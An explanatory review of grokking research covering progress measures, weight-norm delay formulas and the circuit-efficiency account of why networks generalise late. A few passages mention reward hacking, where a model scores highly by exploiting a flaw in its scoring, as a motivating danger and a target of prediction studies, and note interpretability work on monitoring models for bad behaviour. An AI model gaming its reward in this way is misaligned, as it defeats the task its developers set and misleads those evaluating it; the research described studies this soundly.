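| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Begins to fall |
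| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During memorisation, the network fits the training set without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it still answers the training questions correctly, but it relies more and more on the generalising circuit, even for examples it had already memorised, so the excluded loss rises. The sum of the squared weights falls at the same time, which the team took as a sign that weight decay drives the change. During cleanup, the weights shrink much faster, the memorising circuit disappears, and test accuracy jumps.

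The jump in test accuracy comes after the generalising circuit has formed. A network can contain a working generalising circuit and still fail the test because the memorising circuit outweighs it. Suppose on an unseen question the generalising circuit puts the right answer 3 points ahead of a wrong one, while the memorising circuit puts the wrong one ahead by 5. The network answers wrongly. If the generalising circuit's lead grows to 4 and the memorising circuit's shrinks to 3, the network answers correctly, although neither circuit has changed abruptly. Accuracy rises sharply when thousands of questions switch from wrong to right at about the same time.

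The evidence that the circuit forms gradually is stronger than the evidence that it is complete by epoch 9,400. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bent just as grokking began, so some of the circuit's improvement may coincide with the jump. The epoch numbers come from one run, though the team found similar phases in other networks.

A simpler explanation, that accuracy exaggerates the change, can't fully account for grokking, because test loss is a smooth quantity and it also drops sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden gains in language models come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides smooth improvement. According to the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this accounts for some sudden gains but not all.

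### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Nanda and colleagues treated grokking as a small, controllable example of how large models sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers make them bigger or train them for longer. Some of these changes are unwelcome. The team cited Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found that making a model as little as 30% larger could lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Ordinary tests detect such changes only after they have happened. A progress measure might give developers time to react. In the modular addition run, the restricted loss began to fall well before test accuracy rose.

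But nobody watching that run at epoch 5,000 could have calculated the restricted loss, because the team learned the key frequencies from the finished network, and a different random start would have produced different ones. The team's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, can be calculated without knowing the key frequencies. It is high when any few frequencies hold most of the strength in the weights. But it rose sharply only during cleanup, along with test accuracy, so it gave much less warning. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) describes newer work by Sivasankar in which a test of how well the Fourier circuit had synchronised reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. This test still requires knowing in advance that the network will solve the task with waves.

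Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that their measures were specific to small networks trained on one problem and took a great deal of manual work to find. They presented the result as a proof of concept and called for automated methods and for measures that work on any task.

They also conceded that they could not predict when the jump would come. A given restricted loss doesn't reveal whether test accuracy will rise in 500 epochs or 5,000, partly because the answer also depends on how fast the memorising circuit fades. Knowing that a circuit is growing is useful, but it is much weaker than a forecast. (Other researchers have derived formulas for the length of the delay from the size of the weights.)

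Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, objected that such measures track grokking without explaining why it happens. They proposed a simpler one for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

(1/p) · Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i and the sum runs over all p numbers. They argued that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform, which reduces this distance and lets the network extend what it learned from training examples to nearby test examples. The measure is cheap and needs no key frequencies. But in their experiments it moved almost exactly in step with the test loss, so it gave no early warning. It also falls whenever the whole embedding shrinks. In Nanda and colleagues' network, consecutive numbers are 166 degrees apart on the circle for frequency 52, so there the distance can become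 small only if the circle itself does. The measure may therefore owe part of its success to the falling weight norm.

### Measures that work without knowing the task

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the generalising circuit by counting neurons. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, in which only three of the 40 input values affected the answer. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as long as the predictions stayed the same, then counted those that remained. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. A network needs eight neurons to give each combination of the three values its own neuron. The researchers also worked out a six-neuron version,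 so they suspected that the trained networks had learned something similar.

The neurons that eventually came to dominate were mostly inactive during memorization. Their weights began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while the weights in the rest of the network slowly shrank. This fits the picture of two competing circuits, but the weight growth has the same defect as restricted loss as a warning, because the researchers picked out these neurons after training. Measuring the neuron count requires no data beyond the training set, and the count dropped at the same time as the test loss.

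Merrill and colleagues also found that the early phase isn't always pure memorization. In a transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy rose above chance well before grokking. This accuracy matched the share of test questions that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in its memorized training set. On division, where swapping doesn't work, accuracy stayed near zero. The network trained on addition had apparently learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter long before it grokked.

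Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, used a geometric measure called local complexity instead. A ReLU neuron switches on or off as its input crosses a boundary, and between these boundaries the whole network is a linear function. Local complexity measures how crowded the boundaries are near a data point. To calculate it, the researchers placed a small frame of points around the data point and counted the neurons that were on for some of those points and off for others. The calculation doesn't use labels, the loss or any knowledge of the task.

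In many networks, local complexity fell, rose, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the training examples and gathered where the network switches from one answer to another. This leaves a wider smooth region around each example, so nearby inputs are more likely to get the same answer. Humayun and colleagues found that grokking happened during this second fall, including in a transformer trained on modular addition. They also found that long after a network generalises, it learns to resist small input changes designed to fool it, an effect they called delayed robustness. Researchers still use local complexity to study robustness, as in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). It is less useful as an early warning of grokking, because the second fall overlaps with the rise in test accuracy.

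Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of gradual change across several tasks in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They split each network into an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns the representation into logits. To judge the encoder, they grouped the representations by the input's correct answer and projected them onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low critical dimension means the encoder has organised the inputs well.

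The critical dimension fell throughout training on modular addition, composition of permutations in S₅, and sparse parity. Measured on training examples, 20% to 80% of the total fall came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and type of network. The share was only 5% to 50% on test examples, which are a better guide to generalization. So the encoder always made some progress before test accuracy rose, but sometimes very little.

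Chou and colleagues attribute the delay in generalisation to the readout, the network's final layer. Before grokking, the geometry of the representations made updates to this layer favour the training examples over unseen ones. This bias peaked at about the time the network finished fitting the training set, then faded as test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. Nanda and colleagues would attribute the same delay to leftover memorised answers. The two explanations may be compatible, since memorised answers could be stored in a readout fitted to the training examples. In both, the general solution starts to develop before it affects test accuracy.

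### When a reading at the jump misleads

Truong's audit, published in July 2026, shows that the meaning of a measurement can depend on when it is taken. Truong studied effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that an embedding substantially uses. Researchers sometimes take such a measurement when test accuracy rises and treat it as a description of the finished circuit.

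In multilayer perceptrons trained on modular arithmetic, the rank at the jump was three to five times its final value. Truong gave different networks different budgets for the size of their weights. Two networks with neighbouring budgets had ranks of about 46 and 48 at the jump. After much longer training, the first was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12. A researcher who stopped at the jump would have missed the main difference between them. In transformers, the rank at the jump was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

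In the perceptrons, the rank fell at least 10,000 steps after the jump, although some earlier work had reported that the two coincide. The architecture also affects how much of this compression is finished by the time of the jump. In one transformer, 87% was finished, but the share dropped to 25% when Truong added layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network, and changed nothing else.

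Even a long training run can end before a measure settles. In some of the perceptrons, the rank levelled off after grokking and then collapsed a second time. Truong therefore recommends checking that a measure has stopped changing before using it to describe a finished network.

These measures change at different times, which complicates the idea that a single hidden quantity tracks progress. Sivasankar's Fourier measure finishes changing before the jump, Merrill and colleagues' neuron count changes during it, and effective rank can keep falling long afterwards. All three describe the internal structure of networks that grok, but only a measure that reliably changes before the jump could serve as a warning. Truong also describes several attempts from 2026 to build one. In one, Xu used a property of the loss surface as an early signal and found that the length of the warning followed a power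 law.

### Where the programme stood at the end of 2026

Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Researchers typically work out a mechanism from a finished network, then apply the resulting measure to saved copies from earlier in training. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning comes from such retrospective analysis. They conclude that these signals need to pass tests in which researchers make the prediction first, and that nobody has shown that numerical results from grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

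Researchers have had some success predicting reward hacking, one of the dangers that originally motivated Nanda and colleagues, but with measurements that do not require reverse-engineering any circuit. The survey describes a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that predicted future reward hacking in language models during training on human feedback, using signals such as the variety of a model's outputs and how far its behaviour had drifted. The predictions scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

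Two leading interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from the kind of work that produced restricted and excluded loss. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct bearing on AI safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely and now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Monitoring a model's internal activity is still among that team's priorities, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. This monitoring aims to detect bad behaviour as it happens, in training or in use, which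 doesn't require predicting when a sudden jump will occur.

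## The view that the size of the weights controls the delay

Progress measures can show that a general solution is forming, but not how long the network will take to use it. A group at MIT tried to explain the length of this delay, first by the arrangement of the embeddings and then by the size of the weights.

### Parallelograms

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that grokking is the slow formation of a good representation. They studied a simplified network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, which gives the answer. The main task was ordinary, non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to 9.

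Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 and is then given 5 + 9 for the first time. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input as before and outputs 14. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. If all ten embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, every possible parallelogram exists. Liu and colleagues predicted each network's accuracy from its parallelograms, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy.

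Two training sums with the same answer must produce the same output, which is easiest if the decoder receives the same input for both. The team therefore modelled training as a force that pulls such pairs of sums together. It minimizes the average of

|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

over all pairs of training sums with i + j = m + n, where E stands for an embedding. In this model, the embeddings' departure from a line splits into independent patterns, each of which fades exponentially, and the slowest one determines how long generalization takes. Two patterns never fade, but they are harmless, because shifting or stretching the whole line breaks no parallelogram. If the training set is too small, a third pattern may also never fade, and the embeddings can then stay off the line forever. The model puts the threshold at about 40% of the 55 possible sums, and trained networks had a similar threshold.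 With more data than this, the slowest pattern fades faster, which roughly reproduces the OpenAI team's finding that more data shortens the wait.

For a delay to occur, the decoder must also fit the training set before the embeddings become organized. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, along with the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the results by whether training and test accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps. Some networks quickly passed 90% on both, some passed it on neither, and others only memorized the training set. Grokking, in which test accuracy passed 90% at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy, occurred at settings between those that produced quick learning and those that produced only memorization. The researchers concluded that grokking results from badly chosen training settings. In a transformer learning addition modulo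 53, they eliminated it with strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

The model of the embeddings leaves out the decoder, so it doesn't explain what makes a decoder memorize too easily. Three members of the team soon proposed that the cause is a large weight norm.

### An L and a U

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, separated a network's weights into their norm and their direction. For a given norm, they searched for the direction with the lowest training loss by training the network as usual but rescaling its weights to that norm after every step. They called the lowest training loss the reduced training loss, and the test loss of the same network the reduced test loss.

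The reduced training loss looks like an L when plotted against the norm. A network with very small weights can't fit the training set, so its loss is high. The loss falls as the norm grows, then stays near zero, since any extra norm can go into weights that don't affect the output. The reduced test loss looks more like a U. It is high at small norms for the same reason, but it rises again at large norms, where many solutions fit the training set and most fail on other examples. It is lowest in between, at a norm the researchers called w_c. They acknowledged that the U is common in practice but not a proven rule.

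A network that starts with a norm well above w_c can fit its training set without moving far. Its gradient is then almost zero, and weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. If each step removes a fraction γ of every weight, the norm after t steps is approximately

w(t) = w₀e^(−γt)

where w₀ is the starting norm. Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

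With AdamW, γ is the learning rate multiplied by the decay strength, or 0.001 for the values in most of OpenAI's experiments. If the norm has to halve, the delay is ln 2/0.001, or about 690 steps. With a tenth of the decay strength, it is about 6,900 steps. The starting norm matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. If the norm has to shrink to a quarter of its starting value instead of half, the delay only doubles.

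To test this, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark gave one small network random weights and trained a second network of the same design to imitate it from 100 examples. When the second network started with weights at twice the usual scale, it never generalized without weight decay, generalized slowly with a decay strength of 0.03, and generalized much sooner with a strength of 1. Across this range, the time to fit the training set stayed the same, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay. When the network started at half the usual scale, it generalized quickly even without decay. These results agree with the formula, although the researchers chose the task to illustrate their mechanism.

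*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) accepts that the mechanism is plausible but argues that requiring a spherical zone of good solutions, all at about the same distance from zero, is too strict. One reason to agree is that doubling the weights in one layer of a plain ReLU network and halving those in the next leaves every output unchanged but usually changes the norm. The norm alone therefore can't determine whether a network generalizes. At most, it can be a good guide among networks trained similarly.

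*Omnigrok* also exists in two versions that differ on how much the mechanism explains. The preprint's abstract calls the mismatch between the two curves "the cause for grokking". In the conference version, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) call the dependence on weight norm "a cause". The second wording is safer, since OpenAI's division network grokked without weight decay. The researchers allow for other influences in training that might shrink the weights, but their formula doesn't quantify them.

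### Learning addition from 1 + 1 = 2

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, uses a model with only two weights to show the role of weight decay. The model multiplies the first number by w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly.

The weights start at (−1, 1), so the model outputs 0 for its training example, 1 + 1. Because both inputs are 1, the gradient raises both weights by the same amount, and within about ten steps they are close to (0, 2). The model now gets its training example right, but its output is about twice the second number whatever the first number is, so it outputs about 10 for 3 + 5.

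Weight decay then takes the same fraction from each weight. This lowers their sum slightly, and the gradient restores it by raising both weights equally. The net effect is that the larger weight falls and the smaller one rises. The gradient never changes the difference between them, so that difference shrinks at the rate of the decay alone:

w₂ − w₁ = 2e^(−γt)

With γ = 0.001, the difference takes about 2,300 steps to fall from 2 to 0.2. The weights are then about (0.9, 1.1), and the model's answer to 3 + 5 is 8.2. The weights end near (1, 1), which is true addition.

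The example also shows that the delay can be much longer than *Omnigrok*'s formula gives, even when weight decay is the only thing driving the change. The norm falls from 2 to about 1.41, for which the formula gives a delay of about 350 steps. But after 350 steps, the model's output for 3 + 5 is still 9.4. The formula assumes that all the weights can shrink freely, while here the training example prevents their sum from shrinking.

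Musat proves a general version of this result. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the gradient pushes the network almost straight toward the set, so it keeps the network there without moving it along the set. Weight decay moves the network along the set, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The proof requires a smooth network, squared error, extremely small steps and extremely weak decay. Most of the grokking experiments on modular addition used ReLU and cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover them. In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition with squared error, Musat found that the weights' movement matched the predicted direction best during the grokking stage.

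Shrinking the norm leads to the right rule only if that rule has a smaller norm than the other rules that fit the training data. The weights (2, 0), which double the first number, also fit the single training example. If doubling the first number were the intended rule, weight decay would move the model away from it. A complete explanation therefore has to show why the general rule needs smaller weights than a memorized table.

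### Arithmetic at the usual starting size

According to Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, most networks don't grok because they usually start with a norm no larger than w_c. The researchers had to enlarge the starting weights to produce delays on images, text and molecules. But OpenAI's networks grokked arithmetic from ordinary starting weights.

In *Omnigrok*'s explanation, w_c depends on the embeddings. For the numbers 0 to 9, random embeddings put all 55 sums at different points, and the decoder has to learn an answer for each point. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, the sums fall on only 19 points, one for each answer from 0 to 18. The decoder then has a much simpler mapping to learn and needs smaller weights. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for evenly spaced ones.

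Memorizing widens the gap, because the weights grow as the network fits its training set. Weight decay then shrinks them until shrinking them further would noticeably raise the training loss. At that point the gradient starts to matter again. Better-ordered embeddings can keep the loss low with smaller weights, so the network gradually orders its embeddings as its norm continues to fall. This links the theory to the earlier work on parallelograms, since weight decay pushes the embeddings into order. In the simplified model, more training data made this last stage shorter, and with too little data training never reached the general solution.

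They worked out this path in a model with two variables, the norm and the messiness of the embeddings, and real training is more complicated. But a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in the same way as Nanda and colleagues' network, behaved much as they expected. Its norm rose at first, peaked during overfitting, and then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. The time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay across about two orders of magnitude.

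They then started the same kind of transformer at 80% of the usual norm and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, so grokking nearly disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with weight decay, because the researchers controlled the norm directly. The result also narrows the claim, because the norm never fell in this run. A network can therefore generalize without its weights shrinking if they are small enough from the start.

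### Formulas for the delay

Two papers from 2026 turn this idea into numerical predictions. The same four researchers in Hanoi wrote both, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

In March, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed that the delay is proportional to

(1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

where V is the squared norm, measured when the network has memorized its training set and again after it has grokked. This is close to *Omnigrok*'s formula, but it starts from the norm at memorization, so it takes account of any growth before then. Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, the measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 with the formula. That is a test of the formula's shape rather than a forecast, because V_post is known only after the network has grokked.

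The team also trained ten transformers on addition modulo 97 at each of eight decay strengths, with a learning rate of 0.001:

| Decay strength | Networks that grokked | Average step at which they grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
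| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 shortened the delay by a factor of six, where simple inverse proportion would give a factor of ten. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the norm ratio, but some of it remained after they corrected for this. At 2 and above, weight decay kept the weights so small that the networks had no large norm to shrink from, and most or all of them failed to grok.

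The failures at weak weight decay are less informative. The team reports no grokking within 15,000 steps and concludes that the decay was too weak to create a gap between the two norms. But at a strength of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of well over 100,000 steps. The squared norm in those runs had already fallen from about 14,700 to 11,900, so the networks may have needed more time.

To make a real forecast, the team estimated both how fast the norm would shrink and its final value from the 100 steps after memorization. Over 60 runs, the predicted delay was off by 34.6% on average and was too long in 57. The runs differed only in their random starting points and a small change in the input format. All used the same modulus, learning rate and decay strength, so they provide little evidence about other settings.

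In May, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, made a harder test. Their new formula was

delay = ln(V_mem/V*)/(2κηλ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. V* is the squared norm at which test accuracy takes off, and κ corrects for the difference between AdamW and weight decay acting alone. They estimated both constants from ten runs at one combination of modulus, learning rate and decay strength, which gave V* = 2,501 and κ = 0.252. They then kept these values for all other settings. For a network with a norm of about 109 at memorization, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the formula gives roughly 3,100 steps.

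The value of κ means that the squared norm shrank about four times more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. The March paper's measurements also show slower shrinking than decay alone would produce, although the paper reported that AdamW made the squared norm shrink 41% faster than the nominal rate. It used a baseline of 0.1% per step, which is the rate for the norm, whereas the squared norm should fall by 0.2% per step. The two papers also fitted different curves, which accounts for some of the remaining difference between their results.

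On 26 runs with other learning rates (η) and decay strengths (λ), the formula was off by 17.7% on average. Delays vary by about 20% between random starting points, so the formula did about as well as could be expected. The slowest run took 41 times as long as the fastest, but much of that range comes from η and λ, which the experimenter chooses. Any rule that made the delay inversely proportional to ηλ would probably account for a good part of it.

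Adding eight runs with multilayer perceptrons raised the average error only to 18.0%. Truong and colleagues present this as a transfer to a new type of network, but four of the ten runs used to set the constants also used perceptrons. Adding twelve runs with other moduli raised the average to 23.3%, which implies an average of about 38% for those twelve alone. With a modulus of 53, the error was 67%. The twelve runs kept the original η and λ, so their predictions depended entirely on the norms and were much less accurate. V* apparently changes with the task, and the formula does not give its value in advance.

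The May paper also includes experiments that changed the weights during training. Three unaltered networks all grokked within about 4,000 steps. When the team froze the norm at its value on memorization, none of three networks grokked in 30,000 steps, and switching off weight decay at the same point had the same result. The two interventions overlap, because rescaling the weights to a fixed norm cancels most of what weight decay does. Still, the results fit well with *Omnigrok*'s fixed-norm run, in which a network held at a small norm generalized without delay and networks held at a large one did not generalize in the time allowed.

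In another three networks, the team multiplied every weight by 0.9 at memorization. According to the formula, this should have shortened the delay by about 420 steps. Instead, the median delay was 80 steps longer, although with only three networks the team could not rule out a reduction of up to about 350 steps. Truong and colleagues explain this by the direction of the weights. Rescaling all the weights together changes the size of the logits but has little effect on which answer scores highest. To generalize, the network must also change the weights relative to one another. In the runs that grokked, the weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization when test accuracy rose. In the runs with a frozen norm or no decay, they turned only about 12 degrees.

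A smaller norm is therefore not enough, even in the experiments that support this view. Other researchers have reported networks that grok while their norm rises, and neither formula applies to those.

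## The view that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) gave a reason why the general rule should usually need smaller weights than a table of memorised answers. A memorising circuit needs larger weights to fit each new training example, while a generalising circuit already gets the example right. They used this difference to predict two kinds of behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

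### Two earlier versions of the idea

Nanda and colleagues had already sketched the argument in an appendix, labelled as speculation. They reasoned that a memorised solution gets more complex as the training set grows, while the general solution does not, so above some size the memorised solution must be the more complex one. They added that, even at 100% training accuracy, minimising the loss keeps increasing the logits while weight decay shrinks the weights, so each solution settles where the two effects balance. The general solution should settle at a slightly lower training loss, because it reaches any given loss with smaller weights.

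Their networks for other moduli seemed to fit this explanation. With a modulus of 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums, and the networks generalised without any delay. With a modulus of 53, it is only about 840 sums, and the networks never generalised at the usual decay strength of 1 but grokked at a strength of 5. Nanda and colleagues suspected that a network can memorise such a short list with such small weights that only strong decay favours the rule.

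Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, offered a more abstract version. They described a network as a collection of patterns, each of which it learns along an S-shaped curve. At time t, a pattern classifies a training example correctly with probability

p(t) = γ/(1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

where γ is the highest value the probability can reach, α is the speed of learning and b is the time at which the pattern is halfway to its maximum. Grokking occurs when the network learns one pattern quickly but it generalises poorly, and learns another slowly but it generalises well and eventually wins. Adding a third pattern, a quick rule of thumb that also generalises, turns the same model into one of double descent.

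Davies and colleagues found such a rule of thumb in modular division. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which lifts its test accuracy slightly above chance. Its accuracy on the other test questions then falls below chance as it memorises, probably because each answer appears only once in most rows of the table, so the answers memorised for a row are always wrong for its hidden cells. The researchers also compared transformers of different sizes after 400,000 training steps. As size increased, test loss rose and then dropped steeply, much as it does over time in a single run.

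Davies and colleagues assumed that the network favours the slow pattern, which is why that pattern wins in their model. They suggested that weight decay might hinder memorisation but didn't work out how. Varma and colleagues replaced the assumed preference with a measurable quantity.

### Efficiency and the three ingredients

A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. To compare two circuits, one can scale them until their logits have the same average size and then measure the weight norm P of each. The circuit with the lower P is more efficient.

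Efficiency matters because of what training minimises. Varma and colleagues write the total loss as

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) · (weight norm)²

where α now stands for the strength of weight decay. Suppose a network contains two circuits that both answer every training question correctly. Strengthening either one reduces the cross-entropy loss by the same amount, but strengthening the more efficient one adds less to the penalty. The network can therefore keep reducing its total loss by moving strength from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one, long after its training accuracy has reached 100%.

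This explains why the network changes, but not why it starts with the worse circuit. Varma and colleagues therefore need three ingredients for grokking:

1. The task has a generalising circuit that fits the training data, as well as a memorising one.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Nanda and colleagues had already provided good evidence for two of these in modular addition. They had found the generalising circuit and shown that it keeps growing long after the network fits its training set. The claim about efficiency was new.

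### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model that used two fixed lookup tables in place of real circuits. For a training question, both tables give the right answer a logit of 1 and the other 112 answers 0. For a test question, the generalising table still gives 1 to the right answer, but the memorising table gives 1 to a wrong answer.

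Each table has an adjustable strength, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one, and the model adds their outputs. On a training question, the right answer's logit is w_G + w_M, so the training data don't favour strengthening one table over the other. On a test question, the right answer gets w_G and one wrong answer gets w_M, so the model answers correctly only if w_G is larger.

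To control how fast each table's strength grows, the team made the strength the product of two numbers, w = uv, and trained both by gradient descent. Each number's gradient is proportional to the other number, so the strength grows slowly while both are small. Every u starts at zero. In the main run, v starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising table, so after one step the memorising table is 40,000 times as strong.

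The team then removed the efficiency advantage and the speed gap in turn:

| Run | Norm P (generalising, memorising) | Starting v (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

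In the main run, the generalising table started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced most of the memorising table. The total norm fell during this replacement, as it had in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

In the equations, the wait before grokking depends on the strength of weight decay. Once the memorising table fits the training data, its strength stops growing when the remaining gradient balances weight decay. The generalising table is still close to zero, where decay barely affects it, so the same gradient makes it grow exponentially. Weaker decay leaves a smaller gradient, so this growth is slower and the wait is longer. This agrees with the experiments in which stronger decay, up to a point, made grokking happen earlier.

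The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but not that real networks have them. Varma and colleagues built both the tables and the difference in speed into the simulation, and they present it as a check on their reasoning, not as a quantitative model of a transformer.

### How weight decay divides the strength

In the main run, the memorising table lost most but not all of its strength. Varma and colleagues proved a theorem about when the less efficient circuit survives.

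The answer depends on how quickly logits grow as weights grow. Suppose multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. In a plain ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each layer), κ is the number of layers. A circuit with strength w then has a norm of w^(1/κ)P, where P is its norm at strength 1, and its contribution to the weight-decay penalty is proportional to w^(2/κ)P².

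The theorem, numbered D.4 in the paper, concerns any set of circuits that give identical logits on the training data. It describes the strengths that minimise the total loss under ordinary weight decay:

- If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has any strength.
- If κ is below 2, every circuit has some strength, and wᵢ is proportional to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −2.4/0.8, or −3. The tables have norms of 1 and 2, so their strengths should be in the ratio 1 to 2⁻³, or 8 to 1. This split gives a lower penalty than using the efficient table alone. If the two strengths must add up to 9, dividing them 8 to 1 gives a penalty proportional to 8^(5/3) + 4 × 1^(5/3), which is 36. Giving all 9 to the efficient table gives 9^(5/3), or about 38.9.

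With κ = 3, the efficient table alone has the lower penalty instead. Its penalty is 9^(2/3), or about 4.3, while the 8-to-1 split gives 8^(2/3) + 4 × 1^(2/3), which is 8. The threshold is κ = 2 because the penalty grows with the square of the norm. If logits grow more slowly than the square of the norm, each circuit gives diminishing returns, so using several lowers the total penalty. The penalty is lowest with only the most efficient circuit if logits grow faster.

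The ratio of strengths rises steeply as κ approaches 2, but much less so when the circuits are nearly equal in efficiency:

| κ | Ratio for norms of 1 and 2 | Ratio for norms of 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 64 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1.8 | 262,144 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2 or more | All to the efficient circuit | All to the efficient circuit |

The theorem describes the best combination of strengths but doesn't establish whether gradient descent will reach it. With κ = 3 and all 9 units of strength in the memorising table, the penalty is about 17.31. Moving 0.1 units to the generalising table raises the penalty to 17.39, although moving all 9 would reduce it to 4.33. A network could therefore get stuck with the worse circuit.

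Real circuits also don't behave like the ones in the theorem. Varma told AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, that treating the circuits as independent until their logits add up is "completely unrealistic". A network that has memorised its training set and the same network after grokking have much of their norm in the same weights. A network with spare capacity can also build a second copy of a circuit instead of scaling up the first, which doubles the logits but multiplies the norm by only about 1.4.

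In replies to readers under an online post about the paper, also titled *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Shah said the team had expected norm and logits to follow the power law in real networks, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. Shah said their attempts at quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat", but added that they might have measured the wrong thing. The theorem is best read as support for the qualitative claim that weight decay shifts strength towards efficient circuits. It cannot be used to predict reliably how much of the memorising circuit a transformer should keep.

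### Why more data makes the rule cheaper by comparison

The theorem takes the efficiencies as given. To explain why the generalising circuit should be more efficient, Varma and colleagues considered the effect of adding one example to the training set.

Adding examples to the training set should not make the resulting network more efficient. A more efficient network that fits the larger set would also have been the better solution for the smaller one, so training should already have found it. Efficiency can therefore only stay the same or fall as data are added, at least on average and if training finds good solutions. The network doesn't have to change if it already gets a new example right, but otherwise it needs extra weight to fit the example.

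As the training set grows, a generalising circuit's efficiency should stay the same because it gets every new example right, while a memorising circuit's efficiency should keep falling because it gets almost every new example wrong. Varma and colleagues assume that with very few examples, perhaps fewer than five, memorising is more efficient than computing a rule. At some larger size, called the critical dataset size, D_crit, the two circuits are equally efficient.

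In an invented example, each memorised answer adds 2 to the squared norm, and the generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 2,000 to produce the same logits. D_crit is then 1,000 examples. Memorising 500 examples needs half the squared norm of the generalising circuit, and memorising 4,000 needs four times that circuit's squared norm.

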